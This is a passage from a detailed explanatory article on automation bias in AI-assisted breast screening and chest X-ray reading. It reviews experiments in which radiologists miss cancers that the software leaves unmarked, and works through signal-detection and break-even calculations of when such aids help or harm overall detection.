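Only six healthy women had unmarked images, so if the images of all 14 missed cancers were also unmarked, 70% of the unmarked cases contained a cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Readers may have noticed the AI failing and relied on it less than they would at work, in which case the study understates the harm.

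The readers also had little experience with AI, a limitation Hall lists along with the use of a single product. More experience could reduce or worsen the problem. Regular users may learn which cancers a product tends to miss. But in an editorial published with the study, radiologist Paola Clauser warns that readers used to good performance may overlook a later decline, for instance after a software update. Dratsch and colleagues built up such trust deliberately. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, their supposed AI was right on all of the first ten mammograms and wrong on 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

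### Fewer recalls of every kind

In Taib and colleagues' study, readers' median specificity on the 14 healthy women whose images had false marks rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie reproduces one of these mammograms, on which the AI had made three marks with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked an area for recall without AI, and two did so with AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

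With AI, the readers recalled fewer of the women whose cancers it had missed, but also fewer of the healthy women it had falsely marked (61%, down from 79%). Part of the loss in sensitivity may therefore come from a general reluctance to recall anyone. If the odds of recall had fallen by the same factor for the cancers the AI missed, sensitivity would have dropped from 71% to about 50%. The missing marks would then account for only about 11 points of the 32-point loss.

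This estimate is rough because it uses medians from 14 cases of each kind. The false marks must also have affected how readers judged the healthy women. If the low scores reassured readers, the general reluctance was weaker than assumed, and the missing marks caused more of the harm. If the false marks alarmed them, the reluctance was stronger, and the missing marks caused less of it.

Everyone read without AI first, which adds to the uncertainty. Readers who recalled most of these healthy women in the first round could have recalled far fewer in the second, even without AI. Having half the readers start with AI would have shown how much the order mattered.

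A larger Swedish study used the same order and found the same pattern. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, also tested a Lunit product, using 758 mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital, half of them from women with cancer. Two of three radiologists read each case independently, and two of the three discussed any case that either reader had flagged. The group read all the cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it.

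With AI, their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. They missed 39 cancers that they had recalled the first time and recalled 16 that they had missed. In the individual readings before the discussions, the AI's influence was one-sided. Readers changed 168 readings from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. In 57 of those 168 readings, the woman had cancer.

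The same women's original screening results help explain this. The radiologists who had screened them years earlier recalled only 2% of the healthy women, while the study radiologists recalled 33% without AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised how many of the women had cancer and became more willing to recall. The researchers had set the AI's cut-off to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening, and the AI seems to have moved the readers back towards that standard. Readers in a real programme already recall few healthy women, so AI has less room to make them stricter. The loss of sensitivity in both enriched tests may therefore be larger than it would be in practice.

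The Swedish study also measured more than the effect of a missing mark. The AI displayed a score for every mammogram and marked areas that scored at least 10 out of 100, but a mammogram counted as positive only if its overall score was at least 40. A cancer that scored 25 would have been marked but still counted as missed by the AI. Some radiologists may have dismissed a marked case because its score was low.

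Al-Bazzaz and colleagues write that the AI misled readers more often about subtle signs, such as distorted tissue, than about clearer ones, such as calcifications. Their figures do not support this. Readers dropped distortions more often, but most of the women in those dropped cases were healthy. Readers wrongly dropped about 5% of the cases with distortions and 6% of those with calcifications.

### Where the readers looked

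Taib and colleagues' readers made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) on the missed cancer cases when they had AI, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 without it. They took a median of 25 seconds to read cases with no marks, so the difference is less than one fixation per case. That is small compared with the loss of four or five cancers out of 14.

A fixation rate for the whole case also can't show whether a reader who missed the cancer never looked at it, or looked at it and decided it was harmless. The eye-tracking data suggest that readers searched a little less, which could be one cause of the loss. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, overstates the evidence when he writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that these data explained the mechanism.

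Reports of the study differ on which cases showed a drop in average fixation time from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports it for the cancers that the AI missed, and Pesapane also describes shorter looks at the cancer cases. But the researchers' own abstract and Hall both report it for the healthy women with false marks. The drop is therefore better evidence that readers dismissed false marks quickly than that they neglected unmarked cancers.

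According to Taib, the readers' eye movements did not change on cases that the AI got right. This counts against the idea that they were just tired or hurried in the second round, since tiredness or hurry should have affected every case. But the AI correctly left only six cases unmarked, too few to show how readers normally search when there is nothing to find.

Another eye-tracking study had a more favourable result. Diagnostic Imaging reports that 12 radiologists read 150 screening mammograms with and without a different product, Transpara. They separated cancers from normal cases slightly better overall with AI, measured across all possible decision thresholds, but their sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) adds that the radiologists spent more time looking at suspicious areas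 and less on the rest of the breast, and calls this a more efficient search.

Concentrating on the areas the AI marks is more efficient as long as it marks the right ones. If it fails to mark a cancer, that cancer lies in the part of the breast that these readers looked at less. Their sensitivity did not change, but they could still have missed more unmarked cancers and made up for it by finding more marked ones, as happened in the British CAD trial.

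The same limitation applies to studies in which AI improved overall detection. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which general radiologists using AI detected cancers at a rate close to that of breast specialists. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports on a trial in which sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. These figures combine the cancers that the AI found with those it missed, so a large overall gain could hide a drop in radiologists' detection of the cancers that the AI missed.

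### Planted errors on chest X-rays

Researchers in Rhode Island tested six radiologists with a fictitious AI. Each radiologist read the same 90 chest X-rays four times between September 2020 and January 2022, deciding each time whether the patient needed a CT scan. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, each image had a label reading "Normal" or "Abnormal", which the experimenter also read aloud.

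The researchers had chosen the labels themselves. They labelled four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal, and labelled the other 78 images correctly. They told the radiologists, truthfully, that the labels were about as accurate as those from real products. They excluded the results of one radiologist who did not fully believe the story.

In one session, the radiologists believed that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. In another, they believed the researchers would delete it. In the last, they again believed it would stay on file, and a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the label was "Abnormal".

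| Session | Misses on the four cancers labelled normal | CT scans advised for the eight healthy patients labelled abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The rise in misses was statistically significant in all three AI sessions. On their own, the radiologists missed almost none of the four cancers, because the researchers had picked cases that people were likely to get right, so difficulty can't explain the misses with AI. The radiologists had also already seen every image before the AI sessions, which should have reduced misses.

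The differences between the AI sessions are much less certain. Five radiologists each read four cancers, which gives only 20 readings per session, so the drop from 33.0% to 20.7% with the box represents two or three readings. The drop is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the session with the box always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the images for the fourth time, and practice alone may have helped them.

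It's also unclear why the box would reduce misses. It appeared only when the label was "Abnormal", so none of these four cancers had one. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort that they could spend searching the images without boxes.

Believing that the result would not stay on file made less difference. Misses fell from 33.0% to 26.7%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Unnecessary CT scans fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, which was statistically significant. The researchers' explanation is that radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI when the disagreement is recorded. But these radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient or lawyer would see the file.

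The experiment used explicit "Normal" labels, so it is closer to the one by Dratsch and colleagues than to the one by Taib and colleagues. Wrong "Abnormal" labels made the radiologists advise more CT scans for healthy patients, whereas Taib and colleagues' readers recalled fewer healthy women when the AI had marked their images. One possible reason for this difference is that the mammography product gave each mark a percentage. Unlike a bare label, the percentage let readers see when the AI had rated a finding as only weakly suspicious.

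Experience may protect readers better against false marks than against missing ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels on brain scans, some of which had false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false marks as unremarkable when they read without the AI, but only 23.3% when they read with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 63.3% both times. Taib and colleagues' experienced readers also resisted false marks, but they found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different tasks and products.

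In another study with manipulated AI, even experienced radiologists followed wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports automation bias in 41.7% of cases among the least experienced radiologists and 30.0% among the most experienced. It is unclear how far such results apply to other kinds of imaging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* draws its experimental evidence from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology, and notes that nobody has run a comparable experiment on real-time ultrasound.

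### When two readers miss the same cancer

Many breast-screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when AI replaces the first reader. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers. For each case, a random draw decided whether the first reader was the AI or one of five other radiologists. The second readers saw the first reader's findings as boxes on the images and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. In half the cases, they also knew whether the boxes came from the AI or a person.

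Second readers missed 62% of the cancers that the first reader had left unmarked (32 of 52), but only 4% of those that the first reader had marked (13 of 316). The lack of a box seems to have led them to miss cancers.

But two readers who never saw each other's work could produce similar figures. Suppose every reader finds 80 of 100 cancers, while the other 20 are so faint that any reader has a 70% chance of missing each one. Each reader would miss 14 cancers on average. About ten of the second reader's 14 misses, or 70%, would be cancers the first reader had also missed. In the study, first readers missed 14% of the cancers, and 71% of the second readers' misses were shared. Differences in difficulty could therefore account for all of the overlap.

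The study compared AI first readers with human ones and had no second readers who worked without boxes. Second readers were about twice as likely to correct a wrong first reading if it came from the AI rather than a human. They also corrected more errors when they knew who the first reader was (19.1%, against 13.6% when they did not). But these results provide little evidence about omission errors, because 193 of the study's 213 corrections removed a false alarm and only 20 caught a missed cancer.

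In the published results, the AI alone found 83.6% of the cancers and the human first readers found 84.3%, so second readers faced unmarked cancers about equally often in both groups. After the second reading, 85.2% of the cancers had been found when the AI read first and 90.7% when a person did. That works out to roughly 28 missed cancers with the AI as first reader and 17 with a person.

That gap comes from correct AI marks that second readers dismissed, not from the AI's silence. Such dismissals account for 13 of the misses. In the other 15 or so, the AI had also missed the cancer, compared with about 17 misses in which a human first reader had missed it. In this small study, second readers were no more likely to miss a cancer that the AI had left unmarked than one that a colleague had left unmarked.

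## Why does an aid's silence lower detection?

A reader who misses an unmarked cancer either never saw it properly or saw it and judged it harmless. An aid's silence could lead to both errors. Readers who count on the software to find anything important may look at less of the image or stop sooner, and so pass over the cancer. Or they may notice a doubtful area and take the lack of a mark as a reason to dismiss it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a paper on laboratory experiments with CAD, calls these the search and decision stages.

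Timing affects whether an aid's silence can shorten a reader's search, lead the reader to dismiss a doubtful area, or both. If readers look at the marks only after their own search, as the early CAD manufacturers intended, a blank printout comes too late to shorten that search; only the expectation of a second check could do that. But the blank printout can still lead a reader to dismiss an area that looked doubtful on the first pass. When the marks are on the screen from the start, a reader may both search less and dismiss more doubtful areas. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a paper on chest X-rays, notes that concurrent marks may change a radiologist's search from the beginning and that few studies have measured how.

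### Searching less

In *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) measured how an aid affects search. Volunteers without medical training looked for a target in a noisy image while a camera tracked their eyes. Some had an aid that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors, the harmless objects on the screen.

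In the first experiment, the marks showed where a target might be. People with the aid did better overall, but they missed more of the unmarked targets than people without it, and they looked at less of the image. In the second experiment, the marks gave information about what an object was, not where to look. The aid did not help, and people did not miss significantly more of the unmarked targets. This suggests that marks do harm when people use them to guide their search. But the volunteers in the second experiment may have just ignored the aid.

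People may cut their search short without forming any opinion of the aid. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* used eye tracking to control how quickly people found a target, by adding it to the display at a chosen moment. When the target appeared after two seconds, people gave up on displays with no target over three seconds, or 25%, faster than people who saw ordinary displays. They also inspected fewer items than when the target appeared after four seconds. They seem to have judged how long to keep looking by how long a successful search usually took.

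A CAD mark makes a cancer quicker to find. If readers adjust in the same way, they will stop searching sooner on unmarked cases too, even if they know the software misses cancers. But nobody in these experiments had an aid, so the link to CAD is an inference.

In the Transpara study of 12 radiologists, average reading time did not change with AI, but *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports that it fell for mammograms the AI rated as low-risk and rose for those it rated as medium or high. The study's lead researcher told DOTmed, a trade publication, that radiologists seemed to adjust their reading to the level of suspicion the AI assigned. The shorter reading times could mean that radiologists searched less, or that they spent less time deciding about areas they had already seen.

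### Dismissing what they have seen

Researchers can use gaze to separate these possibilities. If a reader never looked near a missed cancer, the search failed, but if they looked at it for a long time, they probably noticed it and rejected it. According to *Sharper screening*, AI did not necessarily change the types of error that led the Transpara readers to miss cancers. If AI harmed detection mainly by cutting readers' searches short, search failures should have become a larger share of the misses. But the comparison combined marked and unmarked cancers, so it could hide a change in the unmarked ones.

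When the AI missed a cancer, readers in Taib and colleagues' study also searched only slightly less than they did without AI, but their detection of those cancers fell by almost half. Unless the few glances they skipped were the ones that would have landed on the cancer, many of these readers must have looked at or near it and still passed the case.

The *Framing the fallibility* paper has more direct evidence of dismissal. In its first experiment, people who had found a cancer were more likely to call it a benign mass when the CAD mark was in the wrong place. The same laboratory found this effect in some of its other experiments but not all. A misplaced mark also differs from an unmarked image, because the reader can compare the cancer with the area the software marked.

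In Skitka's flight task, by contrast, dismissal can explain very little, because a gauge in its red zone was unambiguous. Students who missed one almost certainly either didn't look at it or didn't take in what they saw.

### Attention as a common cause

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both arise when people give less attention to the information they would need to check the automation. Researchers had studied the two separately, complacency as the poor monitoring of automatic equipment by people such as pilots and plant operators, and automation bias in people who use decision aids.

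In this account, complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for attention. A person who must steer by hand while monitoring an automatic system shifts attention towards the steering. Because a good system rarely fails, this usually has no bad consequences, so the person learns that it is safe to monitor the system even less. Noticing a failure can temporarily reverse this.

Parasuraman and Manzey also argue that a person can look straight at something without thinking about it enough to register it. They discuss research in which moving an automated display to the centre of the operator's view did not remove complacency. So besides failing to look at the cancer or deliberately dismissing it, a reader may look at it as usual but think less about what is there. That would fit the small change in eye movements that Taib and colleagues found.

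That flexibility makes the account hard to test. It would be supported if readers looked at the unmarked cancers less often, or if they looked just as often but thought less about what they saw. Competition between tasks also describes a cockpit better than a reading experiment, where the images are the only task. Even in the flight task, the aided students showed no significant improvement in steering.

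### What people do when targets are rare

If an aid is useful, the cases it leaves unmarked contain fewer cancers than average. Psychologists have studied how people search for rare targets for two decades. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. Radiologists and professional airport screeners show the same effect.

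Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner if they have found nothing, and they demand more evidence before they accept that an object is a target. The first change would make people miss targets because they search less, and the second would make them dismiss targets they have seen. If readers treat an aid's silence as a sign that a cancer is unlikely, it could lead to both kinds of miss at once.

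People did not get worse at telling targets from other objects. Wolfe and Van Wert measured this ability with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence. It is how much more suspicious a typical target looks than a typical non-target, in standard deviations. Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", but it is different from the share of cancers that a reader detects, which can fall while d′ stays the same if the reader raises the decision threshold.

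*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between searches where 40% to 60% of the displays had a target and searches where 1% to 30% did. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large shift. The average change in d′, a measure of how well people can tell whether a target is present, was 0.13 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The threshold rose more when the gap in prevalence was larger, and there was no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

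The shift is probably smaller in real screening. It was larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which readers in a clinic seldom find out so soon. Small studies also reported larger shifts than big ones, a common sign that striking results were more likely to be published. The researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

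The effect can occur even when people do not stop searching early. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, studied displays that people monitor continuously, so they never give up and answer "absent". They attribute the extra misses on rare targets to a higher threshold for treating something as a target. Pilots also monitor cockpit displays continuously, whereas each mammogram is a separate case that the reader has to finish.

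In most of these experiments, targets were rare throughout a long series of displays, but an aid's silence applies to only one case, and the next may have marks. Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2012) came closer to this by using the background colour of each display to tell people whether the chance of a target was 10% or 50%. The colour changed when people stopped searching, but not how often they missed targets. A follow-up experiment did find an effect on misses, so information about a single case can probably have some of the same effect as general rarity, but less reliably. Also, few of the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled tested prevalence below 1%, whereas prevalence in both marked and unmarked screening cases is usually below or near 1%.

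### Is relaxing a mistake?

Whether readers should be less suspicious of an unmarked case depends on how much the absence of marks lowers the chance of cancer. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, using an aid with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| | Cancer | Healthy | Odds of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid marks the case | 54 | 1,988 | 1 to 37 |
| Aid is silent | 6 | 7,952 | 1 to 1,325 |
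| All women | 60 | 9,940 | 1 to 166 |

The aid is silent in 7,958 cases, and six of them contain a cancer. Its silence therefore lowers the odds of cancer by a factor of eight, from one woman with cancer for every 166 healthy women to one for every 1,325. The aid is silent for 10% of women with cancer and 80% of healthy women, and dividing 10 by 80 gives the same eightfold reduction. The reduction is the same at any prevalence, as long as the aid's sensitivity and specificity don't change.

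Signal detection theory can then show what an ideal observer, who uses the evidence as well as possible, would do with this information. Suppose each mammogram gives the reader a level of suspicion, *x*, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 among healthy women and 2 among women with cancer, so d′ is 2. The reader recalls every woman whose *x* is above the decision threshold.

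A reader who catches 80% of cancers without the aid must have a threshold 0.84 standard deviations below the mean of the cancer curve, at 2 − 0.84 = 1.16. The reader also unnecessarily recalls the roughly 12% of healthy women who score above 1.16.

The strength of the evidence at any level of suspicion is the height of the cancer curve divided by the height of the healthy curve. For two bell curves with means of 0 and 2, this ratio is:

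L(*x*) = e^(2*x* − 2)

At the threshold of 1.16, the ratio is 1.37, which turns the initial odds of 1 to 166 into 1 to 121. A reader who uses this threshold in effect judges a woman worth recalling if her odds of cancer are at least 1 to 121.

A missed cancer and an unnecessary recall are each as serious as before when the aid is silent, so the ideal observer should still recall women whose odds of cancer are at least 1 to 121. But the starting odds are now eight times lower, so the evidence from the image has to be eight times as strong, which means L(*x*) has to reach 8 × 1.37, or about 11. Solving e^(2*x* − 2) = 11 gives *x* = 1 + ln(11)/2 = 2.20.

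This new threshold lies 0.20 standard deviations above the mean of the cancer curve. 42% of cancers and only 1.4% of healthy women score above it. An ideal observer who would have caught 80% of these cancers without the aid should therefore catch about 42% of them when the aid has flagged nothing.

In marked cases, the threshold should drop instead, to 0.41, because a mark multiplies the odds of cancer by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%). At that threshold, the reader catches 94% of cancers and recalls 34% of healthy women. The table gives the expected numbers for the whole programme.

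| | Cancers recalled, no aid | Cancers recalled, ideal use of the aid | Healthy women recalled, no aid | Healthy women recalled, ideal use of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the aid marks | 43.2 | 51.0 | 245 | 680 |
| Cases where it is silent | 4.8 | 2.5 | 981 | 111 |
| All cases | 48.0 | 53.5 | 1,226 | 791 |

The ideal observer misses about two more cancers among the cases the aid doesn't flag than it would without the aid. These are omission errors by the usual definition, even though the observer reasoned correctly. To catch those two, the observer would have to recall about 870 more healthy women, or 383 for each extra cancer. Overall, the observer finds more cancers and recalls fewer healthy women with the aid than without it. A fall in detection when an aid is silent therefore doesn't prove that people are using it badly.

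In the imaginary programme, the ideal observer misses 3.0 cancers in the 2,042 cases the aid marks and 3.5 in the 7,958 it doesn't, so a marked case is about three times as likely to contain a missed cancer. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) advises radiologists that a mammogram on which the AI has found nothing may be the riskiest scenario for missed cancers, which would be wrong for this programme. The warning makes more sense as a statement about where the aid does harm, because the aid can cause omission errors only where it has failed to mark a cancer.

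The calculation justifies a higher threshold, but not looking at less of the image. A reader who skips part of the breast saves time but has less evidence, which lowers d′. Spending ten more seconds on each of the 7,958 unflagged cases would take 22 hours and at best catch the few of the six cancers that the reader would otherwise miss, though some programmes might consider that worthwhile.

### When silence means less than usual

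The 42% result depends on the aid and the reader making their errors independently, so that the six unmarked cancers are no harder for a person to see than the other 54. In the British CAD trial, the cancers that CAD missed were much harder to see. Readers working without CAD overlooked them about four times as often as the other cancers.

If the six unmarked cancers have a d′ of only 1, the unaided reader catches 44% of them at the original threshold. An ideal observer who knew how faint they were would catch 3% once the aid marked nothing, because even a fairly suspicious image would be weak evidence of such a cancer. The justified loss is therefore proportionally larger for harder cancers, although the aid causes fewer of the misses.

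The software and the reader can also lack independence because they respond to the same features. In that case, a reader who has looked carefully at an area has already used much of the information behind the missing mark. Treating the missing mark as separate evidence would count that information twice, so the threshold should rise by less than the calculation suggests.

An aid's average performance may also be a poor guide to the area a reader is worried about. Suppose the aid marks 90% of cancers overall but only 60% of those that appear as distorted tissue, and it leaves 80% of harmless areas unmarked, whether or not they are distorted. The absence of a mark then lowers the odds of cancer by a factor of eight on average, but only by a factor of two for a distortion. A reader who lowered the odds eightfold in both cases would dismiss too many distortions.

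The calculation further assumes that silence is as informative as usual. In an enriched test set, it may not be.

| Cases | Cancers without a correct mark or label | Healthy cases without a mark or wrong label | Effect of silence on the odds of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary programme | 10% | 80% | 8 times lower |
| Rhode Island chest X-rays (explicit "Normal" label) | 9% (4 of 45) | 82% (37 of 45) | 9 times lower |
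| Alberdi and colleagues' second experiment (no marks at all) | 30% (9 of 30) | 60% (18 of 30) | 2 times lower |
| Taib and colleagues | 35% (14 of 40) | 30% (6 of 20) | 1.2 times higher |

In Taib and colleagues' set, the absence of a correct mark was no evidence that a woman was healthy. An ideal observer who knew how the AI performed on this set would not have raised the threshold. But the readers could not know how it performed, and their everyday experience of screening would have given them good reason to think that an unmarked case was probably normal. The study shows how this expectation harms detection when it is false, but not that it is unreasonable in ordinary work.

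The size of the readers' response was not extreme either. If d′ was 2, an ideal observer's sensitivity would fall from 71% to 39% after learning that the odds of cancer were about five times lower. If a general reluctance to recall would have lowered sensitivity to 50% anyway, the rest of the fall corresponds to a factor of less than two. These figures are rough because nobody knows the true d′ for those 14 cancers.

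In the Rhode Island experiment, cancer was much less likely in cases labeled "Normal." The radiologists were therefore right to become less suspicious when they saw that label, even though they then missed cancers they had caught without it.

Readers are unlikely to calculate any of this, and the evidence suggests they would do it badly. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) reports an experiment with 28 radiologists at two annual conferences. For each imaginary mammogram, the researchers gave them the prevalence of cancer, the aid's hit rate and false alarm rate, and its result. Without seeing an image, the radiologists estimated the chance of cancer on a slider from 0% to 100%.

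Their estimates were too high by an average of 30 percentage points. They overestimated the chance of cancer even after a negative verdict from the aid, including when the aid had a hit rate of 100%. An aid with that hit rate never misses a cancer, so the correct estimate was zero. They also took the aid's false alarm rate into account after a positive verdict but not after a negative one, although it matters for both.

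On these numbers, radiologists trust an aid's silence too little, whereas the experiments with images seem to show them trusting it too much. The slider may explain part of the overestimate, because the correct answer after a negative verdict was never above 5% and almost any careless answer would be too high. The difference may also mean that people do not respond to silence by estimating a probability. A reader who stops searching early, or whose attention drifts, can miss a cancer while believing that the chance of one is quite high.

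### Compliance and reliance

The ideal observer in the example responds to marks and to silence to different degrees. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* calls these two responses compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

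In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend on how often there is a problem when the aid raises an alert (its positive predictive value), and reliance on how often all is well when the aid is silent (its negative predictive value). In the imaginary programme, only 2.6% of marked women have cancer, while 99.92% of unmarked women do not. A reader would therefore have reason to doubt almost every mark and to trust the aid almost every time it marks nothing.

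The second figure makes the aid look better than it is, however, because cancer is rare. Since 99.4% of the women do not have cancer, about 99.4% of unmarked cases would be normal even if the aid placed its marks at random. Readers who judge an aid by how often unmarked cases turn out to be normal will think highly of almost any product.

If people adjust their compliance with an aid's marks separately from their reliance on its silence, they can end up with one and not the other. Suppose a reader in the imaginary programme raises the threshold to 2.20 when the aid is silent, but ignores the marks after seeing so many false ones. That reader finds about 46 cancers, two fewer than with no aid. The benefit in the table depends on both compliance and reliance. Readers in the British CAD trial came close to this pattern. They dismissed many correct marks, yet recalled clearly fewer healthy women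 when there were no marks.

*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* provided early support for treating the two tendencies as distinct. In the experiment, students tried to detect a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to the warnings' accuracy but kept responding to warnings that carried no information, especially when the indicator was built into the display they were judging. The results suggested, but did not establish, that trust has two dimensions.

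Later experiments found that the two tendencies are not fully independent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether an aid's false alarms do more harm than its misses. In their 2007 version, misses reduced only reliance, as Meyer's analysis predicts, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, so people who had seen too many false alarms also relied on the aid less when it was silent.

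In Rice (2009), people searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was prone either to false alarms or to misses and was right between 55% and 100% of the time. False alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance, but each also had a smaller effect on the other. One explanation is that people hold a general opinion of an aid as well as separate opinions of its alerts and its silences.

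The effect of false alarms on reliance is odd, because an aid that gives more of them usually deserves more trust when it is silent. Designers can make an aid miss fewer problems by lowering the level of suspicion at which it raises an alert, but it then gives more false alarms. If the imaginary programme did this until its aid marked 98% of cancers, the same software would leave only about 53% of healthy women unmarked. Its silence would then lower the odds of cancer by a factor of 26 instead of eight. Readers who trusted the silence less because of the false marks would be making a mistake, although it would protect them from some omission errors.

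People can also learn about an aid only from the errors they notice. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Automation* notes that people's dependence on an aid may vary with how obvious its errors are. A mammogram reader sees false marks every working day and can usually recognise them immediately. But a cancer that both the software and the reader missed may be found only years later, at another clinic, and the reader may never hear of it.

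## Does AI-aided screening lose more cancers than it finds?

An aid that makes readers miss more of the cancers it leaves unmarked can still increase the total they find, because it marks most cancers. Let *s* be the share of cancers that the aid marks, *g* the rise in readers' detection of those cancers, and *l* the fall in their detection of the rest. Readers find more cancers with the aid than without it if:

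*s* × *g* > (1 − *s*) × *l*

In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, *l* was 32 percentage points. If an aid with that effect marked 90% of cancers, it would have to raise detection of the marked ones by more than 3.6 points (32 × 10 ÷ 90) to do more good than harm. If it marked only 70%, detection of the marked ones would have to rise by more than 13.7 points.

| Share of cancers the aid marks | Gain needed if the loss is 32 points | Gain needed if the loss is 10 points |
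|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 13.7 | 4.3 |

These figures are only illustrations, because the 32-point loss comes from an enriched test set and the loss in a clinic could be much smaller. The rule also counts all cancers as equally serious and leaves out unnecessary recalls.

An aid can add only a limited number of detections, because readers already find most of the cancers it marks. In the British CAD trial, unaided readers missed 14.0% of the cancers that the aid marked correctly, so a gain of 13.7 points would have meant finding nearly all the cancers it marked.

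In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation in screening mammography*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) make a similar calculation for an extreme case, in which nobody reads the mammograms that AI scores as low-risk. They applied Mirai, a model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year, to 114,229 past mammograms from San Francisco. At one cut-off, it ruled out 75% of the mammograms, including those of 223 of the 864 women with cancer. Radiologists had recalled 141 of those 223 women. They had missed 66 cancers among the mammograms that the AI would have kept, so even finding all 66 would not have made up for losing the 141.

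With a lower cut-off, the AI ruled out 36% of the mammograms, including those showing 30 cancers that radiologists had caught. To make up for that loss, radiologists would have needed to find 30 of the 129 cancers they had missed in the remaining mammograms. Nobody knows whether a shorter worklist would help them do that.

### How often does AI miss cancers?

*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening mammography* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies that ran AI on mammograms from ordinary screening. Five of the studies tested versions of Transpara and reported how many cancers it missed.

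| Country | Cancers included | Cancers the AI missed | Normal examinations it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Found at screening | 7 of 68 (10%) | 47% |
| Germany | Found at screening | 9 of 114 (8%) | 35% |
| Denmark | Found at screening or before the next round | 105 of 1,118 (9%) | 37% |
| Spain | Found at screening or before the next round | 13 of 113 (12%) | 28% |
| Norway | Found at screening or before the next round | 212 of 957 (22%) | 10% |

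The Norwegian study had the strictest cut-off, so the AI flagged few normal examinations but missed more cancers. The review's pooled miss rates, between 0.02% and 0.12%, look far more reassuring because they are shares of all examinations, nearly all of which are normal. Calculated the same way, the 212 missed Norwegian cancers come to 0.17%.

In Norway, radiologists working without AI found 99 of the 212 cancers that the software missed, and only those 99 could have become omission errors. Among cancers the AI missed, Taib and colleagues' readers lost about 45% of their unaided detections. If the Norwegian radiologists lost the same proportion, they would miss about 45 of the 99. To break even, they would have to find about 45 of the 92 cancers that the software flagged and they had missed at screening.

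That would be difficult, because some of the 92 were probably not visible at the time. The software flagged about 10% of normal examinations, so it would have flagged some of these women's mammograms whether or not their cancers were visible. On the other hand, two radiologists read each Norwegian mammogram, and one might catch what the other overlooked.

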